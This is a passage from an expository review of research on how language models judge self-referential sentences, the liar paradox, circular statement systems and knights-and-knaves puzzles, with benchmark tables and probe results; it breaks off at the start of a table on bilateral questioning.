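GPT-4 is now several generations old, and there seem to be no published scores on this dataset for the leading models of 2026. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen et al., 2026) reviews tests of what models know about language, but for this dataset it gives only the 2024 results. The paper's own test measures whether models know grammatical facts about 2,660 languages. GPT-4o did best, with 36.7% of answers correct, which was better than guessing but no better than always giving the most common answer. This score doesn't show how well newer models judge self-referential sentences, because a model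 could lack facts about rare languages and still be excellent at judging an English sentence it is given.

Thrush and colleagues also set aside ten examples that a fellow expert could not understand without an explanation. One begins "Fivetune favors the bold" and continues "After that meal, I was snined." The "four" sound in "fortune" has become "five", and the "eight" sound in "sated" has become "nine". A third sentence states that the number sounds in all three sentences, including itself, "are increased by two". This is true because the third sentence's own number has also been raised, so its "two" stands for "one", which is how much each sound has gone up. GPT-4 called it false. These ten examples would make a good first test for a newer model, although their solutions may now be in its training data.

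### An ability nobody built in

Today's models talk fluently about self-reference. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) argues that this ability came as a by-product of training, and that nobody had to build self-reference into the design of the networks, the hardware or the training process. The main exception is the instructions that tell a model its role, and he thinks a model can behave intelligently without them. Aaronson was responding to the idea that self-reference would be the secret of intelligence, and so of AI, which he and many other readers took from Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

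Aaronson compares this with ordinary computers. A computer can run a program that takes its own code as input, but engineers didn't have to add that feature, because they had made the machine general enough to run any program. Likewise, a model that learns to predict text on every subject learns to talk about Gödel's theorem, and about itself, in the same way that it learns to talk about plate tectonics. Aaronson also points out that the most famous uses of self-reference in logic prove that something is impossible. Tarski's undefinability theorem is an example. Such proofs show the limits of a system, but people don't need them to build one.

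The results from 2024 fit this account fairly well. Scores rose with model size, and the rewritten examples suggest that most of the difficulty lay in skills that are not specific to self-reference. Thrush and colleagues also doubted that training data contains many sentences of this kind, since they take so long to write. If so, a model that judges them well is probably applying a general skill. Aaronson's impression from using GPT 5.6 Pro and Fable, two leading models of 2026, is that they discuss these matters better than most humans. This is plausible, but a model that can explain the liar paradox may not be able to judge two hundred unfamiliar sentences correctly.

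In the comments, Alexis Hunt objected to parts of the argument without really disputing its conclusion. Hunt considered introspection, the ability to reason about one's own thinking, the kind of self-reference that matters most for intelligence. Developers already use models to supervise the training of models, and Hunt saw this as a limited, external form of introspection. Hunt also thought models might be able to introspect, but said it was hard to tell because they can easily make up an account of what they were doing, as people may do too.

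Introspection is much harder than talking about self-reference. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) formally define it as a system's capacity to simulate its own operations, and argue that current models have only "quasi-introspection". Models show some ability to monitor themselves, but the evidence doesn't establish that any model has full access to a description of its own workings. This standard is very high, and humans would presumably fail it too.

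A model can derive the contradiction in the liar paradox without introspection of either kind. "This sentence is false" is about a sentence on the page, so the model can reason about it as it would about any other text. If this depends on general skill with text, a good model should be able to do it.

### The liar with different answers on offer

Current models do derive the contradiction, but their final verdict seems to depend on which answers they are allowed to give, as two polls from 2026 illustrate. Opper, an AI vendor, runs a "roundtable" in which six models vote on a question and can change their votes in response to one another's arguments.

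Opper's *This statement is false* offered only "True" and "False" as answers. Five models voted "False" in the first round, and Claude Opus 4.6 voted "True". After the discussion, all six chose "False".

The most common reason for answering "False" was that "True" leads to a contradiction, but "False" leads to one in the same way. Grok 4.1 Fast noted that "False" loops back to "True" but still wrongly claimed an asymmetry in favour of "False". DeepSeek V3.2 argued that any statement leading to a contradiction is false. This is only half of the derivation, because if we apply the same rule to the claim that the liar is false, we have to reject that claim too.

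Grok also cited Kripke's theory, which leaves the liar without a truth value, and added that this defaults to "False" in a forced choice. The theory has no such default. GPT-5.4 more carefully described the liar as paradoxical rather than an ordinary falsehood, and chose "False" as an imperfect answer but the better of the two votes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's response included the only argument that makes "False" a stable answer, Prior's view that every statement also asserts its own truth. The response left out that accepting this view means giving up the T-schema.

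Claude based its first vote on the idea that answering "True" agrees with what the statement says about itself. When it switched, it called Gemini's argument the most compelling, which was reasonable. But it also accepted Grok's asymmetry and wrote that the other models' agreement made it more confident. The six votes in the final count of six to zero were therefore not independent, so the first-round split of five to one is better evidence of how the models answer on their own.

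The second poll, Opper's *If a person who identifies as a "liar" says "I am lying"*, asked whether that statement is "True", "False", "Both" or "Meaningless noise". All six models chose "Meaningless noise". Five of them had also taken part in the other poll, where they all ended up choosing "False".

Some of the models' reasons are hard to reconcile across the two polls. Gemini's explanation in the first was that the liar asserts a contradiction and is therefore false. Its explanation in the second was that "I am lying" asserts nothing, and it cited Bertrand Russell's theory of types. A sentence that asserts nothing cannot assert a contradiction. DeepSeek's rule that contradictory statements are false would have made "I am lying" false too, but its answer in the second poll was that the statement has no determinate truth value. The models seem to have produced an argument for the best answer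 on each list, so their arguments changed when the list did.

The argument for "Meaningless noise" also has a gap. All six models derived a contradiction from each truth value and concluded that the statement fails to say anything coherent. But a sentence can be meaningful and still be neither true nor false, as Kripke held. Working out what would follow if "I am lying" were true, as each model did, also requires understanding the sentence. Claude cited Kripke to support calling the sentence defective, but then said it has no determinate meaning, which Kripke did not claim.

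The options probably explain much of this, because "Neither true nor false" was not among them and "Meaningless noise" was the closest alternative. GPT-5.4's response described "Meaningless noise" as the "safest choice among the provided options".

The models also gave "Both" little consideration. Claude and Gemini rejected it because it breaks the law of non-contradiction. That argument begs the question against Priest, who rejects that law. GPT-5.4 had a fairer objection, that "Both" requires a non-standard logic which the question had not mentioned.

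The two polls cannot show how large the effect of the options is, because each was run only once, with six models, and their sentences differ. "I am lying" is not quite the liar sentence, since lying usually means saying what you believe to be false, and a liar who is mistaken can tell the truth by accident. The description of the speaker is a further distraction. To isolate the effect, an experimenter would need to keep the sentence fixed, change only the options, shuffle their order and repeat the question many times.

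*Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) discusses related evidence from tests that don't involve paradox, in which models interpret legal terms. In one example, a contractor has insurance for "landscaping" work, and the model must say whether this covers installing an in-ground trampoline. The best models depended less on the wording of the question than smaller models, but could still give implausible answers when they had to choose between yes and no.

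Thrush and colleagues also required models to choose between "True" and "False", even for sentences they would otherwise call ambiguous. This did little harm, because almost all of the sentences have a clear truth value. One exception is "Why doesn't this question have an answer? It does, though." The dataset labels this true, so GPT-4 lost credit for calling it false, although that answer is defensible. For the liar sentence, the same instruction would rule out the answers that most theories of truth give.

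### Paradoxes and false alarms

Giving a model the option of answering "paradox" solves this problem, but a model that called every sentence a paradox would then get the liar right. We therefore also need to know how often a model calls coherent sentences paradoxes.

In an exploratory study from 2026, a researcher gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 85 prompts built around 17 philosophical cases. The model gave exactly the expected label for 47 prompts (55.3%). It recognised 31 of the 32 paradoxes (97%), but it also called 8 of the 17 coherent controls paradoxes. It did not call the other 9 paradoxes, so it was right about 53% of the controls. The average of the two rates is 75%, compared with 50% for a model that called everything a paradox.

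The model used the word "contradiction" just as loosely. In a second set of prompts, the researcher wrote a truth, an ordinary falsehood, an improbable claim, a nonsensical sentence and an impossibility for each of 15 topics. An ordinary falsehood, such as "Paris is in Spain", could have been true, unlike an impossibility such as "Some triangles have four sides". Gemma labelled 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods "contradiction". Perhaps it applied the word to any statement that contradicts the facts. Either way, we learn little when this model calls a liar sentence a contradiction.

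A model's activations may contain distinctions that its answers don't show clearly. The researcher trained a probe to detect paradox, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on activations from layer 18. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on paradoxical and harmless sentences, so guessing gives 0.5. The score is well above that, but it is unclear what the probe detected. Paradoxes tend to share features that harmless sentences lack, such as the words "true" and "false" or particular phrasing, and a probe could use these without representing anything about paradox. With so few cases, it is also hard to check whether the probe works on unfamiliar kinds of paradox. And if a researcher tries many layers and reports the best one, luck will raise the score a little.

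The probes for impossibility gave clearer results. The researcher scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. A probe for truth separated impossible statements from true ones with an AUC of 0.93, but it could not pick out impossible statements among false ones. Its AUC on that task was 0.20, so the impossible statements did not look like especially false ones. A second probe, trained to detect impossibility, separated impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods perfectly (AUC 1.00) on topics left out of its training. The model's activations therefore clearly separated impossible statements from false ones, even though the model gave most of both the same label in its answers.

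*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports a similar gap. It found directions in models' activation spaces that separate categories such as "improbable" and "impossible", and these directions predicted a statement's category better than the models' output probabilities did. A poor verdict therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information.

In Gemma, the direction for impossibility partly overlapped with the direction for nonsense. This overlap may not explain why six models in the poll called "I am lying" meaningless noise, since those models were different and much larger. Impossible statements also differ from paradoxes. "Some triangles have four sides" is simply false, while the liar sentence leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or false. A probe that detects impossibility may therefore not show how a model represents the liar.

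### Training models to find contradictions

In *ParaSuite*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test and then tried to train models to do better on it. They use "paradox" broadly, for puzzles from mathematics and physics as well as semantic ones like the liar. Starting with 60 well-known paradoxes, they had GPT-4o write new ones in the same style, which produced more than 4,900 candidates. Human reviewers, working with GPT-4, then removed those that were trivial, malformed or factually wrong. A candidate counted as a paradox if both the statement and its negation could be derived from the same background assumptions. This left 1,917 items, 1,000 for training and 917 for testing.

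Each model gets two scores. The first is for identifying the contradiction. Half of it depends on whether the model correctly judges whether there is one, and half on two proofs, one assuming the statement is true and the other assuming it is false. Only the best of five attempts at each proof counts. The second score is for explaining where the paradox comes from and how one might resolve it. GPT-4 first assessed every answer, and at least two people then reviewed its assessment and could overrule it.

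| Model | Identifying the contradiction | Explaining the paradox |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 77.1 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 | 69.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.3 | 52.9 |
| GLM-4 | 67.8 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9 | 55.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 64.6 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0 | 27.1 |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the selection process was designed to keep only paradoxes and "contradiction" should therefore be the right verdict on essentially every item. A model that always gave that verdict would score about 50 points without proving anything, and Llama 3.1 8B scored only five points more. The second column is a better measure of understanding, and the gap between the strongest and weakest models is much wider there. The table includes none of the leading models of 2026, so it doesn't show where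 the best models stand now.

The right verdict is also debatable for some items. Chen and colleagues give the example of whether an omnipotent being can create a task that it cannot complete. A model answered that there is no contradiction, because omnipotence does not include the power to do what is logically impossible. It got full credit for this explanation but none for its verdict, because the reference answer was "contradiction". But if the explanation is right, there is no contradiction, so the scoring can mark a model down for solving a puzzle.

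The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from worked examples. Chen and colleagues had noticed that a few words, such as "true" and "false", carry much of the information about the answer. So they estimated how informative each token is about the whole reference answer, and gave more weight to tokens that are more informative than average.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. An answer that denies there is a contradiction gets a large penalty. Steps of a proof can also earn rewards. GPT-4o translates each step into formal logic, and a program called Z3 checks whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. The step is valid if that is impossible.

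| Qwen2.5-7B | Identifying the contradiction | Explaining the paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0 | 42.8 |
| After ordinary training on the same examples | 68.4 | 49.2 |
| After training with weighted tokens | 72.0 | 51.3 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 79.8 | 68.6 |

The final model has only 7 billion parameters, yet it scored slightly higher than o1 on both measures. It had the advantage of training on 1,000 items from the same source as the test. On the semantic paradoxes, its score for identifying the contradiction rose from 59 to 87. On other subjects, its score rose from 85.4% to 90.1% on a set of school mathematics problems and fell from 77.6% to 75.5% on a set of Chinese exam questions.

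Some of the improvement must be real. Even if the trained model called every item a contradiction, it would need about 60% of the credit for proofs to reach a score of 79.8. Its explanations also improved a great deal. But a heavy penalty for denying contradictions also trains a model to find them everywhere, and on a test made up of paradoxes this habit doesn't lower the score. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the trained model finds a contradiction in a sentence that has none. Gemma's false alarms show why that rate matters. To distinguish better judgement from a lower threshold for calling something a contradiction, a test has to include problems that look paradoxical but have a consistent solution, like the ones Bae built.

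## Do models mistake a solvable circle for a contradiction?

The four open models that Bae tested in October 2026 often did. Bae calls this mistake a phantom paradox: a model reports a contradiction in a set of statements that has a consistent solution. The opening example is the circle of three statements that we solved earlier by reasoning:

- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

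The three statements can be true or false in only eight combinations, so we can try them all. For each combination, we assume its values and work out which values the statements would then have.

| Assumed A, B, C | Resulting A, B, C | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| false, false, false | false, true, false | No |
| false, false, true | false, false, false | No |
| false, true, false | true, true, true | No |
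| false, true, true | true, false, true | No |
| true, false, false | false, true, false | No |
| true, false, true | false, false, false | No |
| true, true, false | true, true, false | Yes |
| true, true, true | true, false, false | No |

The only match is the solution we already know, with A and B true and C false. Passing values along the references can't find it, because each statement's value depends on another's and all three stay unknown. Bae hypothesizes that models treat this kind of deadlock as a sign of contradiction, although it shows only that one method of finding the answer has failed.

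### Separating the circle from the difficulty

Bae built 144 circular systems of four to six statements and used a program to check every possible assignment. The main test used 56 systems with exactly one solution, so "INCONSISTENT" was the wrong answer for all of them. In the prompt, Bae defined that label to mean that no assignment satisfies all the conditions. Bae also asked for brief reasoning before the final label, so the models could try assignments before answering.

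Models might give wrong verdicts on these systems because the problems are hard, rather than because of the circle, so each system has a "grounded twin" with the same solution and no circle. To make one, Bae put the statements in a random order and replaced every reference from a statement to itself or to a later one with the truth value that the referenced statement has in the solution. In the following system, A and B are false, C and D are true, and the model has to classify D.

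| | Circular system | Grounded twin |
|---|---|---|
| A | B is true | FALSE |
| B | A is true or C is false, but not both | A is true or C is false, but not both |
| C | B is false and D is true | TRUE and TRUE |
| D | C is true or A is true, or both | C is true or FALSE, or both |

In the twin, we can see at once that A is false and C is true, and then work out B and D.

The grounded twin is also much easier, because it gives away part of the solution. Bae therefore added a "constraint twin", which turns the same logic into a list of conditions in which no statement describes another. The system above becomes 14 conditions on bits. One of them is met if A is 0, C is 0 or D is 1. The models found these lists harder than the circular systems. If difficulty alone made models answer INCONSISTENT, they should give that answer more often on the lists.

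Another possible explanation is that models handle unusual text badly. To test this, Bae renamed the statements in each grounded twin to make several versions with the same logic but different predictability. Bae could then compare each model's results on a circular system with its results on a grounded version that was about as predictable to that model.

### How often the models reported a contradiction

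| Model | INCONSISTENT: circular | INCONSISTENT: grounded | INCONSISTENT: constraints | Correct: circular | Correct: grounded | Correct: constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.6% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 17.0% | 70.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55.4% | 43.8% | 23.2% | 16.1% | 37.5% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.8% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 30.4% | 83.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.5% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 64.3% | 98.2% | 30.4% |
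| All four | 45.3% | 14.3% | 8.9% | 31.9% | 72.3% | 17.9% |

On average, the models answered INCONSISTENT 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for their grounded twins (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2), and 36.4 points more often than for their constraint twins. The second comparison is more telling because the models got fewer of the constraint problems right, yet rarely called them inconsistent. Their most common wrong answer on those problems was UNDERDETERMINED. So the way a problem is presented seems to influence which wrong answer a model gives when it fails to solve it.

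The excess over the controls matched for predictability was 37.1 points, but this comparison largely repeats the first one, because the best control in 159 of the 171 matches was the grounded twin with its usual names. The figure is probably higher than in the first comparison because Qwen, which made few such mistakes, had a match for only 12 of the 56 systems. The circular systems were more predictable to every model than their grounded twins, which is better evidence against the "unusual text" explanation.

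The excess over the grounded twins also varied widely between models, from 57.1 points for Gemma and 43.8 for the larger Llama model to 11.6 for both Qwen and the smaller Llama. Qwen's excess was small because it solved most of the circular systems, while the smaller Llama's was small because it called nearly half of the grounded twins inconsistent too. The smaller Llama's excess could also be due to chance. Even Qwen's errors on circular systems leaned toward INCONSISTENT, which made up 14 of its 22 wrong labels.

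Bae also tested a version of every system that replaced statements that are true or false with registers that are on or off. The excess was 32.1 points with registers and 29.9 with statements. This result suggests that any set of circular definitions might produce the excess, not only the circular dependence of truth on truth that Bae describes as the cause.

The models' verdicts were somewhat informative. The models answered INCONSISTENT for 64% of the circular systems that had no solution and 43% of those that had at least one. But in a set where half the systems were contradictory, only about 60% of their INCONSISTENT verdicts would be right.

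### Sentences that mention themselves

A smaller set of 64 ordinary sentences includes liars, truth-tellers and two kinds of self-referential sentence with a single consistent truth value. That value is grounded in one kind, meaning we can reach it by starting from "unknown", and ungrounded in the other, where we have to try both values. An ungrounded example is "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false." Its equation is x = x(1 − x), whose only solution is 0, so the sentence is false. Prior thought the ordinary liar implicitly says the same thing.

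Qwen labelled every liar INCONSISTENT and every truth-teller UNDERDETERMINED, and it got every grounded sentence right, but it called all eight sentences like the one above INCONSISTENT. Those sentences are only false, because their two halves contradict each other, just as "It is raining and it is not raining" is false. A model can therefore pass a test of liars and truth-tellers and still misjudge a sentence that differs only slightly from them.

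Across the four models, ungrounded sentences drew 23.4 points more INCONSISTENT answers than grounded ones. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because the net difference is 15 answers out of 64, and Qwen's eight mistakes account for more than half of it. Where the right answer was "true", the difference was only 9.4 points, and all of it came from the smaller Llama. The other three models also called many of the grounded false sentences inconsistent, including all eight in Gemma's case. They may have confused contradictory content with the lack of a consistent truth value. Gemma's answers may also partly reflect an older tendency in Google's small models, since Gemma 3 4B labelled most ordinary falsehoods "contradiction".

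### What the models' activations show

Bae also checked whether the models' activations encoded the right answer before the models wrote any reasoning. For each layer, Bae found a truth direction using 128 statements about sums, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70", half of them true. Bae kept only the layers where this direction reliably separated true from false sums that weren't used to find it, then applied it to the activations at the last token of each question.

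If the direction carries information about the answer, it should rank questions whose answer is TRUE above those whose answer is FALSE. It did this fairly well for the grounded twins, with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.85 depending on the model. For the circular systems, the AUCs were 0.44 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. In all four models, the activations were further toward the correct answer for grounded twins than for circular systems, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations.

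We would expect roughly this result if a model can follow a few references while reading a problem but hasn't yet been able to search through the possible assignments. A less interesting explanation may be that a truth direction responds to the words TRUE and FALSE, which appear in the grounded twins and sometimes hint at the answer. None of the control problems seems to rule this out.

An unsolved problem alone does not produce a phantom paradox. The constraint twins' answers were nearly as hard to read from the activations, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.60, yet the models seldom called those problems inconsistent. Bae concludes that phantom paradoxes occur only when the statements' truth depends on one another and the model has not worked out the answer. The constraint twins don't meet the first condition, and the grounded twins don't meet the second.

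The conclusion fits the averages but explains individual answers poorly. In Qwen and the larger Llama, the activations leaned less toward the correct answer when the model went on to answer INCONSISTENT. The smaller Llama showed almost no difference, and Gemma showed the reverse pattern. Bae also did not alter any activations to see whether the verdict changed, so the evidence is correlational.

Several of Bae's predictions failed:

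- Bae expected the models' later layers to keep revising their activations more for circular systems than for grounded twins. The difference was close to zero.
- Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, was supposed to spread more widely for circular systems. It spread very slightly less.
- The constraint twins were supposed to resemble the grounded twins on the internal measures. On the truth direction they looked more like the circular systems.

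A classifier that combined 15 internal measurements distinguished circular systems from their grounded twins almost perfectly within a single model. When Bae trained it on three models and tested it on the fourth, its AUC was 0.98 on the larger Llama and 0.96 on Qwen, but 0.32 on the smaller Llama and 0.05 on Gemma. An AUC of 0.05 means it nearly always picked the wrong member of the pair. Some of the measurements that distinguished circular systems were higher for those systems in some models and lower in others.

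Bae suggests that a truth direction could one day warn users that a model has not resolved a circular problem. The present measure can't do this, because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer.

### How far to trust the result

Bae found the effect in a small pilot, where models answered INCONSISTENT in 10 of 16 responses to solvable circles and 3 of 16 to their grounded versions. Bae then fixed the main hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting any answers in the larger study, so it is unlikely that Bae found the effect by trying many analyses and choosing the best one.

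Individual answers were unstable. The models processed prompts in batches, and the other prompts in a batch can slightly change the rounding in a model's calculations, which can lead to a different line of reasoning in a long answer. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time, 81 of the labels changed. But the changes went both ways, and the excess for circular systems was 30.5 points in the rerun, compared with 27.3 for the same problems in batches. The averages are therefore much more reliable than any single verdict.

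The study also can't fully separate the effects of circularity and deadlock. Some statements refer to themselves and still get a value from outside facts, as in Kripke's construction. But all 56 systems in the main test were both circular and deadlocked, so only the small set of ordinary sentences provides evidence about which of the two matters.

A further comparison suggests that the models don't solve circles by the method in Gupta and Belnap's theory, which is to guess an answer and revise it repeatedly. For 15 of the 56 systems, this method reaches the solution from any first guess, yet the models called these systems inconsistent only 3 to 12 percentage points less often than the others.

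The largest question is whether the effect exists in the leading models of 2026, since Bae tested none of them, nor any model specialised for reasoning. The most accurate of the four models made few of these mistakes, which suggests that stronger models may make fewer still. But the larger Llama, the second most accurate on circular systems, still answered INCONSISTENT about half the time.

### Knights and knaves

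Researchers had tested models on circular statements for years before Bae's study, using puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Raymond Smullyan's 1978 book *What Is the Name of This Book?* contains many of them. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

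Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then Oliver's statement amounts to "I am not a knight", which is the liar sentence, and neither a knight nor a knave can say it. So Zoey is a knave. Oliver's statement now amounts to "I am a knight", which is the truth-teller sentence, and either type can say it. But Zoey's statement must be false, so Oliver is a knight.

Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, write each puzzle as a set of conditions of the form "this speaker is a knight if and only if what they say is true", which is equivalent to Bae's equation x = F(x). They tested six open models on 2,400 puzzles with three to six speakers, each with exactly one solution. The best model, Llama 3 70B, solved 29% of the three-speaker puzzles with the simplest kinds of statement, where guessing would solve 13%. With eight worked examples, it solved 60% of these puzzles but only 20% of those with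 six speakers. The weaker models often confused truth-telling with lying, while the stronger ones mostly made mistakes working out what follows if a statement is false.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in closed models in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. Apart from OpenAI's o1, the best models solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person puzzles. The team also trained models on the puzzles and then tested them on slightly changed versions. The trained models got almost nothing right when knights were the liars, so they had partly learned to rely on the usual roles. But training on puzzles of one size usually improved their scores on other sizes, so they had also learned something more general.

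By early 2025, the best reasoning models could solve most of these puzzles. These are the scores from *Logic-RL*:

| Model | Two people | Eight people | Average, two to eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 99% | 83% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 83% | 81% |
| o1 | 83% | 20% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 11% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 1% | 19% |
| The same model after training on puzzles | 99% | 67% | 89% |

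Scores depend heavily on the setup. Here o1 solved 20% of the eight-person puzzles, but it solved 86% in the 2024 study on memorization. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or different prompts. Training on the puzzles also raises scores a lot. The score in the last row came after training on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people, and in *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 19.4% to 81%.

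Researchers still use these puzzles, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (November 2026) includes a version with two islanders. The newest scores seem to come from *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four small open models on puzzles with two to eight people. Without special training, the models solved between 53% and 58%. Since o3-mini-high averaged 94% in early 2025, the leading models of late 2026 probably solve such puzzles easily.

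We can't tell from these scores whether circularity causes the mistakes, because, as Bae points out, every standard puzzle is circular. Each islander says something about the islanders, so if we keep moving from a speaker to someone they mention, we eventually return to a speaker we have already visited. Without non-circular puzzles for comparison, a lower score on eight speakers than on two may just reflect the extra work. A phantom paradox would also be hard to spot, since models are asked who is a knight and any other reply is marked as a mistake.

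A related type of puzzle contains chains without a circle. In an example from *LiveBench* (2024), the puzzle states that the person at the theater lies. The person at the art gallery says so too, and is therefore truthful. From there we can work out whether four more people lie, one after another. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) combined puzzles of this type with new ones in which some people's honesty stays unknown, although other conclusions still follow. o3-mini-high scored 43% on the mixture, DeepSeek-R1 29.5% and GPT-4o 14.5%. The mixture was evidently hard for the models of the time, but we can't tell from a combined score how much of the difficulty came from the unknown values.

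### Would a solver help?

Bae recommends rewriting circular rules as constraints and giving them to a solver, a program that searches for truth values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. For the three-statement circle, the constraints are that A has the same value as B, B has the opposite value to C, and C is true exactly when A is false and B is true. To classify A, we use the solver to check whether there is a solution with A true and whether there is one with A false.

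| Solution with A true? | Solution with A false? | Label for A |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | TRUE |
| No | Yes | FALSE |
| Yes | Yes | UNDERDETERMINED |
| No | No | INCONSISTENT |

The solver finds a solution with A true and none with A false, so the label is TRUE. This method can't get stuck on a circle, unlike passing values along the references. For a small system like this one, the answer is certain if the conditions are correct.

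The solver is essential to this remedy. In Bae's constraint twins, models get the rewritten conditions and have to solve them without a solver. They report fewer phantom paradoxes, but their accuracy falls from 32% to 18%, and they detect only 16% of the real contradictions, compared with 64% in the circular wording. Rewriting the problem made the models less inclined to answer INCONSISTENT, whether or not that was correct.

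Someone also has to translate the rules into conditions, and a small model may do this badly. Ali and colleagues tested Logic-LM, a method in which the model translates a problem and a solver then solves it. The same four models that solved more than half of the knights-and-knaves puzzles in ordinary prose solved only 3.6% to 9.3% with Logic-LM. The likely cause is poor translation, since a solver given the wrong conditions is solving a different problem. Larger models probably translate much better, and Bae's statements are simpler to translate than most company policies or laws.

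If the solver returns a solution, we can check for translation errors by putting its values back into the original statements, although this doesn't tell us whether there are other solutions. If the solver finds no solution, there are no values to check. A mistranslation could therefore make solvable statements look paradoxical, with what appears to be a formal proof. Before accepting a verdict of INCONSISTENT, a user could have the rules independently translated a second time, or use the solver to find a small group of conflicting conditions and compare them with the original text.

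A solver can also help during training. Ali and colleagues had models write each step of their reasoning in both English and formal logic. A solver checked the steps, and the training rewarded those that followed from the puzzle and added something new, and penalised contradictions. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on knights-and-knaves puzzles from 56% to 93%, compared with 77% when the training rewarded little besides the final answer. The trained model solves the puzzles without a solver.

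But this training could create its own bias. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and the model earns a smaller reward if its translation of the puzzle has no solution. That makes sense for these puzzles, but it gives the model no practice in recognising a real contradiction. The training in *ParaSuite* uses only paradoxes, so it gives no practice in recognising a solvable circle. To handle both, a model would need to train on a mix of the two, worded so similarly that it could tell them apart only by their logic.

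## Do models recognise sentences that are neither true nor false?

Small open models rarely recognise such sentences, at least in the most direct test so far. Seven models were given sentences that are neither true nor false, along with their negations, and on average they answered "Neither" to both in only 5% of cases. Larger models often describe the liar sentence as having no truth value, but this answer is hard to interpret because "neither" can mean several things.

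### Five meanings of "neither"

| What "neither" may mean | Example | A clearer reply |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence has a truth-value gap | "The present king of France is bald" | "France has no king, so this is neither true nor false." |
| The model doesn't know | "The number of stars in the universe is even" | "It may well be one or the other, but nobody knows which." |
| The sentence is meaningless | "Seven the of quickly" | "These words don't state anything." |
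| More than one answer fits | "This sentence is true" | "It could consistently be either, and nothing decides between them." |
| The model declines to answer | "The death penalty is wrong" | "I would rather not take a position on this." |

The first example is a failed presupposition. Someone who says that the king of France is bald, or that he is not bald, takes for granted that France has a king. The philosopher P. F. Strawson concluded that the question of truth doesn't arise when there is no king. Bertrand Russell had earlier argued that "The king of France is bald" is false because it asserts that there is a king.

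The liar sentence doesn't belong to any one row because philosophers classify it differently. Kripke says it has a truth-value gap, others call it meaningless, and Priest would reject "neither".

Philosophers also disagree about borderline cases of vague words, such as "John is tall" when John is 1.75 metres tall. Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable places to draw the line between tall and not tall. They say the sentence is neither true nor false because it is true for some of those places and false for others. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that there is a sharp line but we can't know where it is. On their view, "neither" is wrong and the right reply is "I don't know".

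Tests of vague sentences, like tests of paradoxes, therefore can't treat "neither" as the only right answer. But they can check whether a model uses "neither" in the same sense each time, and whether it distinguishes sentences that are neither true nor false from sentences whose truth value is unknown.

### Asking two questions instead of one

Bilateral questioning gets more information out of a model by asking separately whether it can affirm a sentence and whether it can deny it. There are four possible outcomes:

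| Can the model affirm it? | Can the model deny it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| No | No | Neither |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

"Deny" has to mean "show to be false" here. If it only meant "refuse to accept", a gap theorist would deny the liar, and the outcome would be "false".

*Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) defines gaps and gluts in much the same way. It calls a sentence a gap if neither the sentence nor its negation is in the set of sentences deemed true, and a glut if both are. But a sentence and its negation may both be missing from the set a model affirms just because the model lacks the relevant information.

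The two questions can't even distinguish all the views about the liar. *First Degree Entailment, Symmetry and Paradox* (2017) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Terence Parsons about a logic that allows both gaps and gluts. Someone who accepts this logic will assert neither the liar nor its negation, whether they are sure that the liar is a gap or can't decide if it is a gap or a glut.

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026), an extended version of a 2025 paper, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues used bilateral questioning to check factual claims. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two collections, GPQA and SimpleQA, half with the right answer and half with a wrong one. In one prompt, they asked a model to end its reply with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY", and in another with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". They repeated each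 question and took the majority answer. For comparison, they simply asked the models whether each answer was true or false.

They tested three large models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones from the same companies. The scores below are macro-F1 scores, which measure accuracy on true and false statements separately and average the two. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

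| Questions | Models | One question | Two questions | Share given a verdict with two questions |
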